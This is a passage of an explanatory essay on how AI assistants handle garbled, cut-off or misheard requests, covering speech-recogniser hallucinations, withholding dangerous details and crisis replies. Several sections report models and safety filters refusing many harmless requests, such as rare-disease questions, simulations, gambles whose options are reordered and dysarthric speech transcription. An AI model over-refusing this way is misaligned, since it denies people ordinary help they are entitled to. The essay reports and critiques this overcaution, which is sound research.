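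Larger commercial models handle familiar examples well. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models, including Claude Opus 5, refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of requests in XSTest, a set that includes safe questions with dangerous-sounding words. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%. A low refusal rate on an old test is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle garbled phrases well, since these are often unfamiliar.

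Many refusals now come from a separate filter instead of the model. On one set of difficult harmless requests to Opus 5, a filter blocked 17.4% and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly reports that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. But Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters to block some harmless uses, and accepted this in exchange for a wider safety margin.

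These filters can block a large share of ordinary work in the fields they cover:

- **Rare diseases.** In July 2026, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reported that Fable 5 refused nearly every question in a test of diagnosing rare diseases. Three other models, including the older Opus 4.8, refused none.
- **Simulations.** In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, Fable 5.1 refused 41% of the items and Opus 5.5 also refused 41%, nearly all because of a filter for cyberattacks. Fable 5 had refused 80%, so the newer filters are better, but they still block a lot.
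- **Gambles.** *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Opus 5.5 to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In one version of the task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did.

The last result is the most worrying for garbled requests, because the order of the options shouldn't affect whether a question is safe. The filter also gave no reason for refusing, so a user can't tell that one misheard word caused the problem and can't correct it. Filters that block a request before the model starts its reply also give the model no chance to restore the missing word.

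A model can even refuse when its only task is to transcribe speech. Moure and colleagues found that Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe 52% of short voice-assistant commands from people with dysarthria when it was given a description of the speaker's condition. It treated the commands as instructions to itself and replied that it couldn't fulfil them. People whose speech is already hard for software to recognise may therefore be refused for reasons unrelated to their request.

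Reconstructing first could lead a charitable model to explain away a real threat, so the model needs some evidence that the words are damaged before reinterpreting them. "I want to hurt my brother" is a complete sentence, and nothing in it suggests that "hurt" should be "hug". The model should also keep any serious alternatives to its best reading, because otherwise it would discard the 2% chance of an overdose before weighing it.

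There is also a case for a filter that ignores the model's interpretation, because someone who can mislead the model about what a request means could otherwise mislead the filter too. A developer may reasonably accept more false alarms in return for this independent check when the risk is helping with biological weapons, but has much less reason to when a programmer asks about a child process.

### Leave out the dangerous detail

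Suppose a caller asks, "What can I mix with bleach to", and the line cuts out. They probably want to clean something, so the assistant can advise them not to mix bleach with other cleaning products and ask what they're trying to clean. It shouldn't guess a dangerous ending to the question and then answer it.

If a message cuts off at "How many of these tablets is too m—", the user is most likely asking about the maximum dose. The assistant can direct them to the limit on the label and explain what to do if they have already taken more. It shouldn't volunteer the lethal dose, because a cautious parent doesn't need it and a person thinking about suicide could use it.

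If a user never stated the dangerous part of a request, the assistant has little evidence that they wanted it. If the assistant leaves it out, a harmless user who wanted it can usually get it by asking one more question. If the assistant guesses and supplies it, a person who means harm may learn something they didn't know to ask for, and nobody can take the information back.

Dangerous details can also keep people safe. Bleach labels list particular combinations because people need to know which ones to avoid. Someone who has already mixed two products and feels ill needs specific advice about those products. The rule should therefore cover details that mainly help a person cause harm, such as quantities and steps, but not warnings.

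The rule can also frustrate professionals. A nurse may have a good reason to ask about a toxic dose, even if the dictated question loses its ending. But the nurse can finish the question, and the assistant can then judge the complete request in context. The rule only stops the assistant from guessing the dangerous part, and doesn't settle what the assistant should do once the user has supplied it.

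### Do not accuse anyone over a doubtful word

Sometimes the alarming words come entirely from the speech recogniser. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper in April and May 2023. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said.

In one recording, a speaker describes a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed the remark correctly and then added several muddled sentences, which mention a "terror knife" and describe him killing a number of people. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful:

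| Kind of invention | Share of invented passages |
|---|---|
| Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes | 19% |
| False names, relationships or health conditions | 13% |
| False authority, such as made-up websites or thanks to viewers | 8% |

Some passages fell into more than one group. If 19% of the invented passages were in the first group, they affected about one recording in 400. One person asking one question would rarely encounter this, but a busy call centre could produce several such recordings a day.

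About half the recorded time came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of their recordings and 1.2% of the other speakers' recordings. People with aphasia tend to pause for longer. About 41% of the time in their recordings contained no speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper was filling the silences with invented text.

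These figures are out of date. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had produced invented text still did, though 9 of the 12 came from people with aphasia. The original count was also probably too low, because Koenecke and colleagues found invented text by transcribing each recording twice and looking for differences. They would have missed any that came out the same both times.

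Other companies' recognisers invented nothing comparable on those 187 recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen the recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison couldn't show where other recognisers failed. Whisper's failures mattered because by 2024 developers had built it into everything from call centres to voice assistants, according to an engineer who spoke to Fortune (2024).

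Later recognisers invent words too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check seven recognisers, four based on Whisper and three from Nvidia, on recordings of company earnings calls. All seven invented words, in 21% to 44% of the recordings. These are not everyday rates, because the researchers chose recordings on which the recognisers disagreed.

Most of the inventions were short stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay". "Yes" and "yeah" were also common, and an invented "yes" could approve a payment. GPT-4o mini rated the inventions and judged that at least a quarter of those from each recogniser seriously changed the meaning. The inventions were also hard to detect. The best detector for one version of Whisper found 58.5% of the recordings that contained them, and nearly half its alarms were false.

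Silence and background noise remain a particular problem for speech recognisers. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) used 1,810 clips of music, room noise and other sounds without speech, and reports that Whisper writes a sentence anyway. It also notes that developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass on its mistakes. Other developers' recognisers do better on noise but still invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for about 25% of files that contained only noise. A model trained to recognise when the sound was uncertain produced text for 4.5%.

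Developers can reduce invented text by retraining part of a speech recogniser. *AURA* (2026) reports that this cut the share of clips without speech for which Whisper invented text from 89% to 2%, while its error rate on clear speech rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%. One method cut the share below 1%, but the recogniser then got 15% of words wrong on clear speech. Such a recogniser might avoid inventing a threat but garble a real call for help.

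An invented phrase at the end of a transcript looks much like the stray words that Zhang and colleagues added to harmless requests. A recogniser could therefore invent a violent phrase that leads a model to refuse a harmless request. Refusing would be annoying, but an accusation could do lasting harm. Koenecke and colleagues warn that an institution might flag invented violent speech and hold it against a job applicant or someone using a government chatbot.

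An assistant should not accuse a user, report them or record a suspicion because of a word it isn't sure they said. It can still decline to help without guessing at their motive. Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a child process, and the transcript omits "process". If the assistant replies, "I'm not sure I heard that correctly. What are you trying to do?", the programmer can supply the missing word, whereas "I can't help you hurt a child" accuses them of something they may not have said.

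The best argument against this rule is that an alarming transcript is sometimes accurate. If a caller says "I'm going to shoot him tonight" over a bad line, someone could die while the assistant waits for a perfect transcript. But the assistant can respond to the danger without accusing the caller, for example by asking whether anyone is at risk right now. If a company has people who review possible threats, the system can send them the recording and a transcript with the doubtful words marked. A reviewer who listens to the call may quickly realize that the caller is a photographer talking about a client.

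Transcribing the recording again before anyone acts would also help. Text that the recogniser added but nobody said often changes from one attempt to the next, while words the person said tend to stay the same. This is only a partial check, since a recogniser that transcribes "pills" as "bills" may well do so twice. A different recogniser gives more independent evidence, except for stock phrases such as "thank you", which many recognisers add when nobody said them.

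### Help first in a possible emergency

A message from someone in crisis may be vague, misspelt or cut short, and the person may not be able to explain it. Most research has looked at vague or indirect messages rather than garbled ones. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had five models released in 2024 and 2025 reply to 2,044 mental health messages. GPT-4o mini then rated the replies using instructions from experts. It gave the worst possible rating to 0.26% of replies from GPT-5 nano, the lowest share of the five models, and 2.79% of those from Grok 4 Fast, the highest.

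These averages look low partly because about 60% of the messages didn't suggest a crisis. For messages about self-harm, the share of harmful replies ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 nano to 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast. All five models handled indirect or ambiguous signs of danger poorly and relied too much on standard replies.

Refusing to talk to someone in crisis can be a safety failure. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Phi-4-mini refused or avoided engaging with 21% to 28% of them, the highest rate of the eight. Most of the others rarely refused. But on posts from a Reddit forum, an AI judge using a checklist found at least one fault in 18% to 64% of replies, depending on the model. The most common fault was too little attention to what the person said.

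Goel and colleagues then tried two ways of helping the models. Labels that described the suicidal themes in a post made models refuse less, but four of the eight models gave more faulty replies to the Reddit posts, and none gave significantly fewer. The researchers also worked with clinicians to write instructions for acknowledging the person's distress, checking for immediate danger and connecting them with support. These worked much better. Faulty replies fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often generally refused less. With both labels and instructions, only 2% to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts were faulty.

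The size of that improvement is uncertain because some of the same researchers developed both the instructions and the checklist, so a model that followed the instructions was likely to score well. Even so, the comparison with the labels shows that identifying a crisis did not by itself lead to a good reply, so an assistant that correctly changes "bills" to "pills" could still respond badly.

Developers report uneven progress on newer models. On OpenAI's difficult self-harm prompts, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.846 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934 in August 2026 (higher is better). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rarely refused harmless requests but had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. A change to the system prompt on claude.ai largely fixed this, but it may not help people who use the model through another company's app.

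Anthropic also tests its models on ambiguous messages, including indirect expressions of distress. These tests are closer to what a garbled message requires, but an indirect message can still contain no errors. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues compared clear messages with garbled versions of the same messages, so their results don't show how much garbling matters. Typos can change a model's medical advice even when the meaning is clear, so they probably affect its responses to crisis messages too.

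When a message might describe an emergency, the assistant should immediately offer help that is safe under every plausible reading and ask what the user meant in the same reply. If the user wrote "bills" but may have meant "pills", it could say, "Did you say you've taken all your pills? If you have, call emergency services now, even if you feel all right. What did you take, and when?"

This advice works whether the person took the pills deliberately or by mistake, so the assistant doesn't need to find out which first. If the person was talking about bills, they can say so and lose only a few seconds. The advice should come before any long explanation, because someone who is losing consciousness may not answer a second message. Once help is on the way, the assistant can ask directly whether they meant to hurt themselves.

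But an assistant can also assume an emergency when there isn't one. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle mental health conversations, marks down replies that wrongly assume a crisis as well as weak replies to a real one. A person who mentions feeling low and gets a list of helpline numbers may feel that the assistant has stopped listening. People who see the same warning every day may also ignore it when they need it, just as they learn to say yes to every confirmation prompt.

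Slurred speech can be a sign of an overdose or a stroke, but it is also how some people with dysarthria speak all the time. An assistant that treated slurring as an emergency would alarm those users with every request. If the assistant has permission to remember how a user normally speaks, a sudden change is much better evidence of an emergency than slurring alone. Without that history, it should look for other signs, such as confusion or a mention of pills.

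Sometimes the possible readings call for conflicting advice. Telling someone to lie down and sleep may be fine if they are tired and dangerous if they have taken an overdose. The assistant should then give only advice that is safe either way, which may be only to contact emergency services and stay with another person. If the user doesn't reply, the assistant can't assume they are fine. Developers need to decide in advance whether it should repeat the question, alert a contact the user has chosen, or bring in a person who can listen to the recording.
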